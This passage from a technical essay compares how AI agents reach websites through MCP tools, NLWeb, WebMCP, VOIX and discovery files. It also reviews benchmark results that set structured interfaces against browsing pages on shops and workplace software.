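    "required": ["order_id", "reason"] } }
```

The call itself is much shorter:

```
{ "name": "cancel_order",
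  "arguments": { "order_id": 1042, "reason": "changed_mind" } }
```

If the shopper has already paid, the server should return a tool execution error, a type described in the *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification. This is an ordinary result marked as an error, with text that may help the model correct itself, such as "Order 1042 is already paid. Request a return instead." Protocol errors, the other type, are for faults such as an unknown tool name, which a model is less likely to be able to fix.

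A server can also pause a call to get more information. It returns the result type `input_required` with a question, such as whether the shopper really wants to cancel. The client collects the answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the head of product at the database company Supabase gives two intended uses: confirming the cost of a new project before creating it, and confirming a query that would delete data. In its preview of the release, Model Context Protocol (2026) also describes an extension called MCP Apps, which lets a server send an interactive HTML page that the agent's application shows to the user, so a machine interface may still include a screen for the person.

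### Why MCP's tool list no longer follows the task

Until this revision, an MCP server could behave somewhat like a hypermedia server. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, gives the example of a database server that added `query` and `list_tables` to its tool list once the agent had called `connect_database`. A shop could have added `cancel_order` when the agent opened an unpaid order and removed it after payment.

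The specification now forbids this. The list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests. It may still depend on the user's permissions and change over time, for instance when the shop installs a new version of its server.

Alexander's main reason is caching. If a list might depend on the session, a client has to fetch it again in every session, even though most servers' lists never change. When an agent starts s subagents that each need the tool lists from v servers, the number of list requests grows with s × v. Under the new rule, the subagents can share the lists, so the number grows only with v.

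Sessions had also proved unreliable. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, so anything a server had stored under the session was gone by the next call. Most desktop clients kept the same session across unrelated conversations until the application closed. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not refer to the session number at all, and 2.5% stored application data under it. These figures suggest that removing sessions will affect few servers, but they don't measure how many servers changed their tool lists during a task.

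Alexander recommends explicit handles instead of the changing list. The database server always lists `query`, but `query` requires a `connection_id`, which the agent can get only from `connect_database`. If the agent calls `query` without a valid `connection_id`, the error message names the tool to call first. A shop would likewise have a `create_basket` tool that returns a `basket_id` for later calls. Nothing in the protocol marks the `basket_id` as a handle, so the model has to infer how the tools are linked from the names and descriptions.

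Order 1042 already has an identifier, so `cancel_order` stays in the list after payment. This is reasonable because the shopper may also have an unpaid order and still need the tool for it. A hypermedia server can include a cancel form in one order's record and omit it from another's, but an MCP tool list applies to the whole server.

The shop could still offer different actions for different orders. A tool for viewing an order could return a field such as `"allowed_actions": ["cancel_order"]`, since the specification permits any structured data in a result. A result can also include links to further documents that the client can read. But the specification doesn't define `allowed_actions`, so the model would have to infer the field's meaning from its name.

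In other respects, the revision brought MCP closer to REST. Each request now contains everything the server needs to process it, as Fielding's style requires. Lists also come with caching instructions. The release announcement calls every request "self-describing", roughly in Fielding's narrow sense of a message that a program can process without other context.

The revision is final, but older versions remain in use. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the client in the official TypeScript toolkit still begins with the 2025 handshake by default. Servers that depend on sessions can stay on the old version until their developers rewrite them. MCP is an open specification with its own governance, produced outside the main web standards bodies. Minutes published by W3C (2025) report that the "loudest concern" of its architecture group was that MCP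 would not last. They describe Anthropic's decision to move MCP to a neutral foundation, under the Linux Foundation, as a response.

### A question endpoint: NLWeb

NLWeb, an open-source project that Microsoft announced in May 2025, gives a website a single main operation, which is to answer a question. The site sets up an address ending in `/ask`, and an agent sends it a question in ordinary language. The software searches the site's content, uses a language model to rank the matches, and returns them as data. For a question about cheap trail shoes, part of the answer might be:

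```
{ "name": "Trail shoe", "url": "https://shop.example/p/88",
  "score": 87,
  "schema_object": {
    "@type": "Product",
    "offers": { "@type": "Offer",
                "price": "80", "priceCurrency": "EUR" } } }
```

The terms "Product", "Offer" and "priceCurrency" come from schema.org, a shared vocabulary for things that websites commonly describe. Many sites already embed schema.org records in their pages for search engines and can reuse them for NLWeb. A client that supports the vocabulary can tell that 80 is a price in euros without interpreting a label. NLWeb therefore uses a modest version of what the Semantic Web's supporters wanted. An NLWeb site can also act as an MCP server that offers a tool for asking the site questions.

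The agent doesn't need to learn the shop's search filters, because it can put its criteria in the question. But NLWeb is designed for finding information, so it doesn't help with cancelling order 1042. The schema.org vocabulary has terms for an order's status, and its `potentialAction` property can attach an action and its address to a record. That would be close to a hypermedia form, although the agent would need another layer to carry out the action.

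### Functions inside the page: WebMCP

WebMCP puts tools in the web page itself. The page registers a JavaScript function with the browser, together with a name, a description, an input schema and a callback, which is the code that runs when an agent calls the tool. Using the current form of the API, as Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document it for Chrome, the page for order 1042 could contain:

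```
const controller = new AbortController();

await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "cancel_order",
  description: "Cancel the unpaid order shown on this page.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      reason: { type: "string",
        enum: ["changed_mind", "wrong_item", "too_slow"] } },
    required: ["reason"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async ({ reason }) => {
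    await cancelOrder(1042, reason);
    return "Order 1042 is now cancelled.";
  }
}, { signal: controller.signal });

// After payment:
controller.abort();
```

An agent in the browser requests the page's current tools and calls one with arguments that match its schema. The browser then runs the tool's callback in the page, with the user's session and state, according to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*. The agent needs no separate credentials for the shop, and the callback can use the same code as the page's own cancel button. The setting `consequentialHint` marks an action as significant or irreversible, so the browser or agent can ask the shopper to confirm it.

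The last line of the example removes the tool, so its availability depends on the state of the order. The agent can listen for a `toolchange` event, fetch the list again and find that `cancel_order` has gone. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises developers to register tools when they are useful in a certain page state and unregister them afterwards. Klepper and Beaufort note that packages for the page-building frameworks React and Vue can register tools conditionally. A shop using one of these packages could tie the tool to the condition that already decides whether to show the cancel button.

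According to MCP Playground, removing a tool during a call broke the call in versions of Chrome before 153. A cancel tool that removed itself after succeeding could therefore have failed to report that the cancellation had succeeded.

WebMCP doesn't require a shop to work this way. A developer could permanently register one `cancel_order` tool on every page, with the order number as an input, and the agent would again have a flat list of tools.

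A second version of WebMCP needs no JavaScript. The developer adds attributes to an ordinary HTML form, in the manner of the booking form shown by Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*:

```
<form toolname="cancel_order"
      tooldescription="Cancel order 1042">
  <input name="reason"
         toolparamdescription="Reason for cancelling" required>
  <button type="submit">Cancel order</button>
</form>
```

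This is hypermedia with a few extra labels. The shop probably leaves this form out of the page once the shopper has paid, because a person shouldn't see it then either. The tool disappears with the form, so the developer doesn't have to maintain a separate list of tools.

In both versions, WebMCP tools exist only while the page is open, according to Chrome for Developers' *When to use WebMCP and MCP*. MCP does not have this limit. With WebMCP, an agent that starts on the shop's home page must use the page or another tool to get to order 1042 before it can find the cancel tool.

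WebMCP is still a draft. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's specification, *WebMCP*, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. The April 2026 draft had only a placeholder for the version based on HTML forms and placed the API under `navigator.modelContext`. By October, Chrome's documentation used `document.modelContext`, as in the example above. In November, Chrome and Edge were running origin trials, which let websites sign up to test an unfinished browser feature with the public.

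### HTML tags for tools and context: VOIX

*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme called VOIX, which adds two new HTML tags. A `<tool>` tag declares an action with its name, description and parameters. A `<context>` tag describes the current state in plain text, for example that order 1042 is awaiting payment. VOIX is a research prototype built as a Chrome extension.

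When a shopper makes a request, the extension puts the page's context before the message and sends both to the model with the available tools. If the model calls a tool, the extension triggers an event in the page, and the page's own code carries out the action. If the tool has a `return` attribute, the agent waits for the result before it replies. The extension monitors the page for changes, so the agent loses access to a cancel tool as soon as the page removes its tag.

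VOIX also limits what the model and the website can see. The model receives only the tools and context that the website has declared, while an agent that reads the page could see everything on it. This protects the shopper's data on the page only if the website's developers choose carefully what to declare. The shopper's messages go directly to the model's provider, so the website doesn't see them.

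Schultze and colleagues tested whether developers could learn VOIX in a three-day hackathon. Sixteen participants, in teams of two or three, built six applications, including a graphic design studio, a fitness planner and a project management tool. In a survey beforehand, about four in ten respondents described their web development experience as basic or non-existent. The participants had a workshop, documentation with code examples, mentors and access to a capable model.

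All six teams produced working applications. VOIX averaged 72.3 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, compared with a usual average of 68. Several teams had little trouble making their tools depend on the application's state. The design studio and the fitness planner offered editing tools only after the user had selected something to edit. The teams found it harder to decide which tools were worth having, and sometimes settled for basic ones that create, read, update or delete a record.

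The study shows that developers can, with help, add VOIX to small applications they write from scratch. It did not include an established website or a comparison group using another framework. Schultze and colleagues expect trouble in large, older codebases, where a developer may add a feature to the page and forget to add the matching tool.

The paper also measures latency in three of the hackathon applications. It compares VOIX with Comet, a commercial AI browser from Perplexity, and with BrowserGym, a research framework for browser agents, running GPT-5-mini. These are the times in seconds for six of the eleven tasks:

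| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add a blue triangle | 2.32 | 27.21 | 25.29 |
| Rotate the green triangle | 1.11 | 89.12 | failed |
| Export as an image | 1.30 | 10.12 | 4.25 |
| Create a full week's training plan | 14.38 | 229.52 | 1,271.00 |
| Start day 1 of the plan | 1.07 | failed | 26.27 |
| Report on tasks in progress | 1.30 | 4.43 | 6.90 |

Across the eleven tasks, Comet and BrowserGym took between 3 and 88 times as long as VOIX when they succeeded. Comet failed once and BrowserGym twice. Schultze and colleagues attribute the gap to the other agents having to work out what a page offers, act on it and check the result, often several times.

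That is a plausible explanation, but the systems also differ in their harnesses, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the interface. The applications also favoured VOIX, because their developers built them to demonstrate it. Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the advantage depends on the tools. A tool that only imitates one click saves little time, while one that creates a whole training plan saves a lot but is no use for a goal its developer didn't anticipate.

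### How an agent finds the description

An agent needs a service's address before it can use these layers. With MCP, someone normally enters the server's address in advance. Registries make the address easier to find. The MCP project opened a public registry in preview in September 2025, and independent directories such as Glama also list servers. Someone still has to choose a server and connect it, and the user still has to log in.

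WebMCP avoids this search. According to the directory page *What Is WebMCP?*, the browser's agent finds the tools when the user visits a site's page, with nothing to install or configure. VOIX works the same way once the user has the extension, though in both cases the shopper or the agent must still find the shop.

A well-known address is a further option. This is a fixed path that means the same thing on every website, so that a program can try it without any prior knowledge of the site. Choi (2026), in *The AI Discovery Endpoint*, proposes `/.well-known/ai` as the place where a service lists what agents can do with it. For the shop, the file could be:

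```
{ "aiendpoint": "1.0",
  "service": { "name": "Example Shop",
    "description": "Sells outdoor clothing and shoes" },
  "capabilities": [
    { "id": "cancel_order",
      "description": "Cancel an order before payment",
      "endpoint": "/orders/cancel", "method": "POST",
      "params": {
        "order_id": "integer, required",
        "reason": "string, required" } } ],
  "auth": { "type": "oauth2" } }
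```

Anyone can read the file without logging in, because agents need it to learn how to log in. The file names the login method and may link to documentation, but the agent still has to get the shopper's permission. An agent that gets a "not found" response should wait, preferably for 24 hours, before trying the site again.

The format is shorter than OpenAPI because it describes each input in a brief phrase and leaves out examples. Choi estimates that a file with five operations would take 200 to 800 tokens, compared with 3,000 to 15,000 for the same information in HTML documentation, but the draft reports no test with agents. However, a program can check a call much more exactly against an OpenAPI schema than against a phrase.

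Choi recommends that agents keep the file for 24 hours. That makes sense for a list of everything the shop can do, but the file cannot show whether order 1042 can still be cancelled. Choi also acknowledges that the file would make it easier for attackers to map a service automatically.

The proposal has little official standing. It is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF permits references to drafts only as work in progress. Choi's draft dates from March 2026 and expired on 24 September. Some sites instead publish an `llms.txt` file, a plain-text index of pages for language models, which mainly helps an agent find documents and doesn't define operations.

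### Comparison with hypermedia

The main differences from the hypermedia shop are as follows.

| Layer | When the client learns what is possible | Does the offer change with the order's state? | Where the meaning is | Who writes the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermedia API | With each response | Yes | Link names, form fields and text | The service's developers |
| OpenAPI | Before use, from a file | No | Descriptions and schemas | Usually the API's provider |
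| Function calling | With each model call | Only if the harness changes the list | Descriptions and schemas | The agent's developer |
| MCP, July 2026 | From a list that it can cache | Not through the list | Descriptions, schemas and error messages | The service or a third party |
| NLWeb | With each answer | It has no operation for cancelling | schema.org terms and text | The website, often by reusing existing data |
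| WebMCP | On visiting the page | Yes, if the page removes the tool | Descriptions, schemas and form labels | The website's developers |
| VOIX | On visiting the page | Yes, if the page removes the tag | Descriptions, parameter types and context | The website's developers |
| AI discovery endpoint | Before use, from a file | No | Short descriptions | The service's operator |

WebMCP and VOIX come closest to restoring state-dependent actions, largely because they are part of a page that already changes with the order. An MCP server can still stop an agent from cancelling a paid order, but the agent may have to try before it learns that it can't. For a cancellation, this means one failed call. The missing information would matter more if the server didn't check the order's state properly, because nothing else in the exchange would stop the mistake.

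Removing tools from the page also brings back hypermedia's planning problem, because the agent has no warning that paying will remove the cancel tool. A WebMCP developer could solve this by stating in the payment tool's description that paying ends the right to cancel.

With all these layers, the model must still judge from ordinary language whether an action suits the shopper's goal. Only NLWeb is built around a shared vocabulary, and that vocabulary describes the things on a site better than the actions available there.

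The layers also differ in whether an outsider can supply a missing description. If the shop has an API but no tools for agents, another developer can write function definitions or an MCP server for it. WebMCP and VOIX, however, are meant for the website's own developers, who have to decide what agents will want to do there. Chrome for Developers' *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* (2026) says there is "no one right answer" to that question. If the shop's developers don't think to include cancellation, a visiting agent will have to use the button.

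## Do agents do better on the web with structured interfaces than with pages?

In most published tests, agents complete more web tasks through structured interfaces than through pages. But these tests rarely change only the interface. The structured version often also has better search, a different harness or a hand-picked set of operations, and these differences account for some of the gain.

### API calls on WebArena

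Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, ran the first well-known comparison on WebArena's replica websites. The 812 tasks involve a shop, its admin pages, GitLab, a forum modelled on Reddit, and a map. All three agents used GPT-4o. The first operated pages through the accessibility tree and succeeded on 14.8% of tasks. The second wrote Python code that called the sites' APIs and succeeded on 29.2%. The third, a hybrid that could do both, succeeded on 38.9%.

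One task was to count a user's commits (saved code changes) to a GitLab project. The browsing agent logged in, found the project and scrolled through the list of commits until it had used up its 15 steps, then answered zero. The API agent requested the list and counted the matching entries in three lines of code.

The results differed a good deal by site:

| Site | API operations | API quality | Pages only | API only | Both |
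|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GitLab | 988 | Good | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | Good | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | Fair | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop admin | 556 | Fair | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 31 | Poor | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks across two sites | – | – | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

The researchers rated the quality of the operations and their documentation themselves. The agent did as well with the map's 53 operations as with GitLab's 988, so the number of operations evidently matters less than whether they suit the tasks. The forum originally had 18 operations, no documentation and no way to vote on a post through the API. Song and colleagues added 13 operations and had GPT-4o write documentation from the forum's source code. The API agent's success rate on the forum rose from 9.4% with the original operations to 18.9% with the larger set.

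An outside agent could not have done this, because it would have had neither the source code nor permission to add operations. Even for the other sites, the researchers looked up the documentation by hand and gave it to the agent, so the scores don't account for that work.

They also checked whether the available APIs covered 100 randomly chosen tasks, and found that half were impossible with the APIs alone. The API agent completed 33 of the other 50, and failed the rest because it misunderstood the task or made a faulty call. One example of missing coverage was a task to remove a product's negative reviews. The API agent could not do it because the shop had no API operation for deleting reviews. The browsing agent struggled because the task took too many steps. The hybrid agent used the API to find the product's address, then opened the page and deleted the reviews there.

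The hybrid's score on the forum is harder to explain. The two methods alone solved 10.4% and 18.9% of the forum tasks, so an agent that always picked whichever one worked could have solved at most 29.3%. The hybrid solved 51.9%. Some tasks presumably needed both methods. The hybrid also ran in a different harness from the browsing agent, with Python available throughout, which may have helped it use pages better.

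The API agent also cost more than browsing, at about $1.20 per task compared with $0.10. The hybrid cost about $1.40. Dividing by the success rates gives roughly $0.70 per completed task for browsing and $4.10 for API calls. The API agent cost more mainly because its instructions included a summary of every available operation, and GitLab had 988.

### The same comparison with newer models

These scores are now out of date. Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard, updated in May 2026, has a top score of 74.3%, against 78.24% for people. The 2024 hybrid agent is in 19th place, below several systems that use only the browser. One of these, Kimi K2.5, scored 58.9%, about 20 points more than the hybrid agent. The leaderboard mixes different harnesses and submission rules, so small gaps between entries mean little, but a 20-point gap is large enough to show that a modern browsing agent can beat a 2024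 agent that had both pages and APIs.

In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether APIs still help newer models. They reran the hybrid agent with five such models, with and without the APIs, leaving out the tasks that span two sites. With the APIs, GPT-5's score rose from 36.5% to 49.9% and GPT-5-mini's from 19.3% to 38.9%. All five models gained at least 12 points. This is better evidence for APIs than the 2024 figures, because the model and harness stayed the same in each comparison.

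The harness mattered at least as much, though. In a different harness called WALT, which also shows the agent screenshots, GPT-5 completed 52.9% of the same tasks with no added tools. That is three points more than it completed with the APIs in the hybrid harness. So an operator could improve GPT-5's results about as much by improving the way it uses pages as by connecting it to APIs.

If a site has no API, a model can write tools for it by recording useful sequences of clicks as functions. When GPT-5 used tools that GPT-5-mini had written in WALT, its success rate fell from 52.9% to 50.9%, while the much weaker GPT-5-nano's rose from 24.4% to 28.6%. Lou and colleagues conclude that such tools mainly pass on ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. Tools that GPT-5 wrote for itself added only about one percentage point on each of the two sites tested.

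A strong model seems to benefit much more from an API than from a recorded sequence of clicks. The recorded clicks give the agent a shortcut through the page, while an API can return the complete list of commits that the page shows one screen at a time.

### Four shops with four interfaces

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025), from the University of Mannheim, is the fullest comparison of the newer layers. It uses 91 tasks and four simulated shops from WebMall, a benchmark by Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025). The shops list 4,421 product offers collected from real shops' pages. Typical tasks include finding every offer for a certain processor across all four shops, and buying a product and completing the checkout.

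The researchers built an agent for each of four interfaces:

- The HTML agent clicked through the shops' ordinary pages, which it read as accessibility trees. It could also store notes as it went.
- The MCP agent called tools for searching, filling a basket and checking out. Each shop had its own tool names and data format.
- The NLWeb agent put its questions to each shop's NLWeb endpoint, and all four shops replied in the same schema.org format. It had tools for the basket and checkout too.
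- The RAG agent (for retrieval-augmented generation) searched one index of text that a crawler had collected from all four shops' pages. It never visited the shops, and bought products through special functions.

For searches, the main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of the agent's answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of all correct answers that the agent found:

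F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the shops have five matching offers and an agent returns four, three of which match. Then P is 0.75, R is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. The completion rate counts only answers that are exactly right, so this one would score zero.

Each agent ran with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The averages were as follows.

| Interface | F1 | Completion rate | Tokens per task | Cost | Time |
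|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HTML | 0.67 | 57% | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |
| RAG | 0.77 | 68% | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |

The HTML agent used 1.7 times as many tokens as MCP, 3.4 times as many as NLWeb and 5.2 times as many as RAG. It also took about five times as long, because it needed an average of 23 steps per task. The savings in tokens and time are much larger than the gains in accuracy.

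The MCP token figure is the least reliable. In the conference version of the paper, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2026) report about 98,000 tokens per transaction for MCP with GPT-5, roughly half the 193,000 in the earlier report. None of the agents used prompt caching, which makes repeated input cheaper. Caching would probably have reduced the HTML agent's cost most in absolute terms, because almost all its tokens were input.

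How many tokens NLWeb saves over MCP also depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4, MCP used about 232,000 tokens per task and NLWeb 46,000. With GPT-4.1 they were nearly equal, with MCP at 30,000 and NLWeb at 29,000. A shared data format may well save tokens with some models, but not with all.

### Where pages kept up

The four groups of tasks gave quite different results. These are the F1 scores averaged over the four models:

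| Task type | HTML | MCP | NLWeb | RAG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specific product | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Vague requirements | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Cheapest offer | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Basket and checkout | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Vague tasks include finding a compact keyboard suited to remote work or a processor that fits a given motherboard. On these tasks, the HTML agent did better than both the MCP and RAG agents. With GPT-5, the strongest of the four models overall, its lead over MCP was wider, at 0.78 to 0.65. GPT-5 also found the exact cheapest offer more often through pages than through any other interface, though it beat RAG by only three percentage points.

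Steiner and colleagues' analysis of the mistakes GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made with the three other interfaces suggests a reason. With MCP, GPT-4.1 returned 199 wrong products and missed 45 correct ones. Most of the wrong ones were near misses, such as a pair of memory modules instead of a single module of the same total capacity. The agent could get structured product data, but it still had to judge whether a product met all the requirements, and this was apparently the harder part.

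The pattern differs for checkout tasks, where MCP scored at least 0.86 with every model, while HTML ranged from 0.56 with GPT-5-mini to 1.00 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's score shows that the pages were usable, but GPT-5 scored only 0.64 on them, which Steiner and colleagues attribute to trouble with navigation and filling in forms. This group has only 15 tasks, so one failure changes the completion rate by nearly seven points.

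In the conference version, which covers only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, the structured interfaces and RAG scored an average of 11 F1 points higher than HTML. HTML was one point ahead of MCP on both vague searches and cheapest offers, and all of MCP's advantage came from specific searches and checkout. With GPT-5, agents completed 69% of all tasks using HTML, 73% using either MCP or NLWeb, and 79% using RAG. The gap of four percentage points between HTML and MCP is about four tasks out of 91.

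The models date from 2025, and leading models have improved considerably since. But an April 2026 revision of WebMall by Peeters and colleagues still describes the tasks as challenging for agents that use pages and run on GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

### Better search or a better interface?

The Mannheim comparison has a confound that affects most of its tasks. The MCP, NLWeb and RAG agents searched with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This kind of search can find relevant products even if their descriptions use different words from the query. The HTML agent had to use each shop's own search box, which runs an ordinary free-text search. If the HTML agent found fewer products, the cause could have been the page or the search engine behind it.

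A cleaner test would add two agents. One would use ordinary pages with the embedding index behind the search box, and the other would use MCP tools with the shop's original search. Comparing all four combinations would separate the effect of the interface from that of the search.

Still, I doubt that better search explains the whole difference. Searching by meaning should help most with vague requests, but the HTML agent compared best on those. Its biggest deficit among the search tasks was on specific products, which often have an exact model name that an ordinary search box ought to find. These tasks can require up to 11 offers from several shops, so an agent opening page after page may lose track or stop too early. The HTML agent may also have made up for poor search in vague tasks by looking through more of each shop. The published averages can't distinguish these explanations.

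The HTML agent also worked without screenshots, because adding them to the accessibility tree had lowered scores in earlier WebMall experiments. But the effect seems to depend on the harness and model. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots to the hybrid agent with its APIs switched off, its success rate rose from 39.6% to 46.7% on WebArena's shop admin site and from 38.7% to 42.5% on the forum. With the APIs available, screenshots added only 2.2 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. A comparison without screenshots may therefore understate how well agents can use pages and overstate the benefit of APIs.

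### Reading pages in advance

The RAG agent had the best average F1 in the Mannheim study and used the fewest tokens, but its product information came from the shops' ordinary pages. A crawler had downloaded the pages and removed the markup and navigation before adding the text to the index. To find products, the agent didn't need the shops to offer an API or a self-describing interface, and it didn't need to click through a live website.

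RAG had another advantage that has little to do with how a page describes itself. One query covered all four shops, while the MCP and NLWeb agents had to query each shop separately. Agents with any of these interfaces typically made no more than six queries per task. The RAG agent could use most of those to refine its search, but the others needed four to search every shop once. Steiner and colleagues think this partly explains why RAG with GPT-5 did so well on vague requests.

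An agent that had only the index of crawled text could recommend a product but not order it, because crawled text has no working buttons. The researchers gave the RAG agent Python functions for adding products to a basket and checking out, so its checkout scores measure how well it used a hand-made API.

An index also goes out of date. Steiner and colleagues note that someone has to crawl the sites regularly, which matters for prices and stock. Some sites block crawlers, and others load their content in ways that crawlers handle badly. A public index would also not contain order 1042, because the shop shows that order only to the shopper who placed it. RAG is therefore a serious alternative for public information that changes slowly, but it is of little use for acting on a private account.

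### A smaller description of the page

Another approach keeps the page and adds a short machine-readable guide to it. *webMCP* (Perera, 2025) proposes a file that lists a page's fields and buttons, along with each one's role and how to locate it. This is not the browser API WebMCP described in the previous section.

Perera reports that the file cut token use by an average of 67.6% compared with HTML, though the paper's abstract gives 65%. Average token use fell from 3,228 to 692 for a shop, from 1,390 to 646 for a login page, and from 2,318 to 676 for a page with changing content. "Response quality" was almost the same, at 97.9% with the file and 98.8% with HTML.

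The token saving is plausible, since a list of the important elements is shorter than the whole page. The quality result is much less useful because the paper doesn't explain what counted as a good response or who scored it. It also doesn't report how many purchases or logins the models completed, although it labels the quality scores a "success rate comparison" in one figure.

The number of model calls makes me more sceptical. The study used 1,890 calls, which equals its three scenarios × six methods × seven models × 15 repetitions, so each trial apparently consisted of one call. An agent that searched for a product, put it in a basket and paid would normally need several. The quality score seems to measure single answers about a page, and a model could answer well without being able to finish the task.

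The test pages were also small. Perera estimates that agents usually work with pages of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Pages that large could increase the percentage saved, but they would also increase the chance of leaving out an element the agent needs. The shop scenario ran 13% faster, but the login scenario ran almost 20% slower.

In a follow-up with the website software WordPress, token use fell 57% over 270 calls and average quality rose from 0.54 to 0.68. These scores are so far below the 98% in the main test that the two tests clearly weren't similar in difficulty, but it is hard to say more without a scoring method.

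### The first measured tests of WebMCP

Supporters of the browser API have cited stronger results. In an August 2026 message to a W3C mailing list, Farolino, who works on the proposal, quoted independent developers who found WebMCP "3-8x cheaper" and "4-5x faster" than operating the page. Farolino also conceded that supporters could better document why agents need WebMCP.

The most detailed public results come from nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026). nekuda promotes WebMCP, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it published the result for each task, including the ones that went badly. Agents made 2,352 attempts at 49 tasks on eight test sites, including an appointment calendar, a ticket seller, an invoicing system and a shop. Some agents could use only the site's WebMCP tools, and others used screenshots, the accessibility tree, or screenshots together with the page's structure.

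The fairest comparison is between agents from the same model family. The tokens, costs and times here are medians per task.

| Model family | Interface | Success rate | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | WebMCP | 98% | 4,504 | $0.011 | 8 s |
| Claude | Screenshots | 86% | 46,347 | $0.108 | 45 s |
| GPT | WebMCP | 97% | 2,584 | $0.005 | 7 s |
| GPT | Screenshots | 91% | 16,315 | $0.038 | 23 s |
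| Gemini | WebMCP | 98% | 4,453 | $0.004 | 7 s |
| Gemini | Screenshots | 88% | 23,857 | $0.020 | 34 s |

The best agent without WebMCP was Browser Use, which combined screenshots with the page's structure. It succeeded in 94% of attempts, about three percentage points below the WebMCP agents. But its median task cost $0.091, about eight times the median for the Claude agent with WebMCP. As in Mannheim, the difference in cost was larger than the difference in success.

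The savings grew with the length of the task. WebMCP was 6 times cheaper than the other methods for questions that took one or two steps, and almost 12 times cheaper for transactions of 8 to 15 steps. An agent that uses pages has to read the page again after each action, whereas a WebMCP tool returns a short result. Booking a haircut took Claude about 13,600 tokens and 15 seconds with WebMCP, and about 176,000 tokens and two minutes with screenshots. Claude succeeded in all six attempts either way.

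This reverses the cost result from *Beyond Browsing*, probably because the operation lists differ in length. The GitLab agent's instructions included a summary of 988 operations. The WebMCP agents used too few tokens to have included a list nearly that long. A structured interface saves tokens only if its descriptions are shorter than the page content they replace.

The success rates are less reliable than they look because failures were concentrated in a few tasks. WebMCP agents failed 25 of 1,029 attempts, and 21 of those failures came from one task, buying a T-shirt as a guest. GPT with screenshots bought the shirt in all six attempts and Gemini with screenshots in all three, but every WebMCP agent failed every time. Since the failures didn't depend on the model, the most likely cause is a missing or broken checkout tool.

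The screenshot agents failed to list the services in the appointment calendar in all 15 attempts, while the agent that read the accessibility tree succeeded every time. The services may have been in a closed menu, whose contents don't appear in a screenshot. This task and another about the same services account for 29 of the screenshot agents' 84 failures. The comparison covers only eight sites, so one awkward menu or bad tool can noticeably change the overall result.

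Some of the success checks are also lenient. One task was to book an appointment and cancel it, but the recorded check only requires the database to contain two customers, so it would pass an agent that never cancelled the booking. Another task specifies a black T-shirt in size M, but the check only requires that a basket exists. The checks are equally lenient for every interface, so they don't obviously favour WebMCP, but they make the 97% and 98% figures less reliable.

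More importantly, the sites already had WebMCP tools, and those tools suited the tasks almost perfectly. Apart from the T-shirt purchase, WebMCP agents failed only four times in 1,008 attempts. A shopper on a live website could easily ask for something its developers had not anticipated. There still seem to be no published tests on live commercial sites, where the tools and the requests come from different people.

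For such requests, the obvious design is a hybrid agent that tries the site's tools first and uses the page when they fail. In the T-shirt task, a hybrid could have searched for products efficiently with the tools, then checked out on the page, which at least some screen-using agents could do. nekuda did not test a hybrid agent. It would have to recognise that a tool had failed and work out how much of the purchase it had already completed before continuing on the page.

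## Why do tool catalogues sometimes do worse than the screen?

A tool catalogue, the whole set of tools that a service offers to an agent, often suits its users' tasks much less well than the WebMCP tools in nekuda's benchmark did. In several tests, agents with such a catalogue completed fewer tasks than agents that used the screen, and in the largest test they completed roughly half as many.

### Three ways into workplace software

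That test is *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, by researchers at ServiceNow, a company that sells software for IT support and other office services. They set 330 tasks on ServiceNow's own platform, 192 on GitLab and 207 on ERPNext, an open-source program for accounts, stock and staff records. Typical tasks included ordering a laptop, inviting someone to a project and creating a sales invoice. Scripts reset the system before each task and checked the result.

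Three kinds of agent attempted all 729 tasks. The first could use only the MCP tools from an existing open-source server for each system, which the researchers did not extend. The second operated the system's pages in a browser, and the third called the system's API from a terminal. None had documentation in the main comparison. The table gives success rates and average cost per task.

| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal |
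|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
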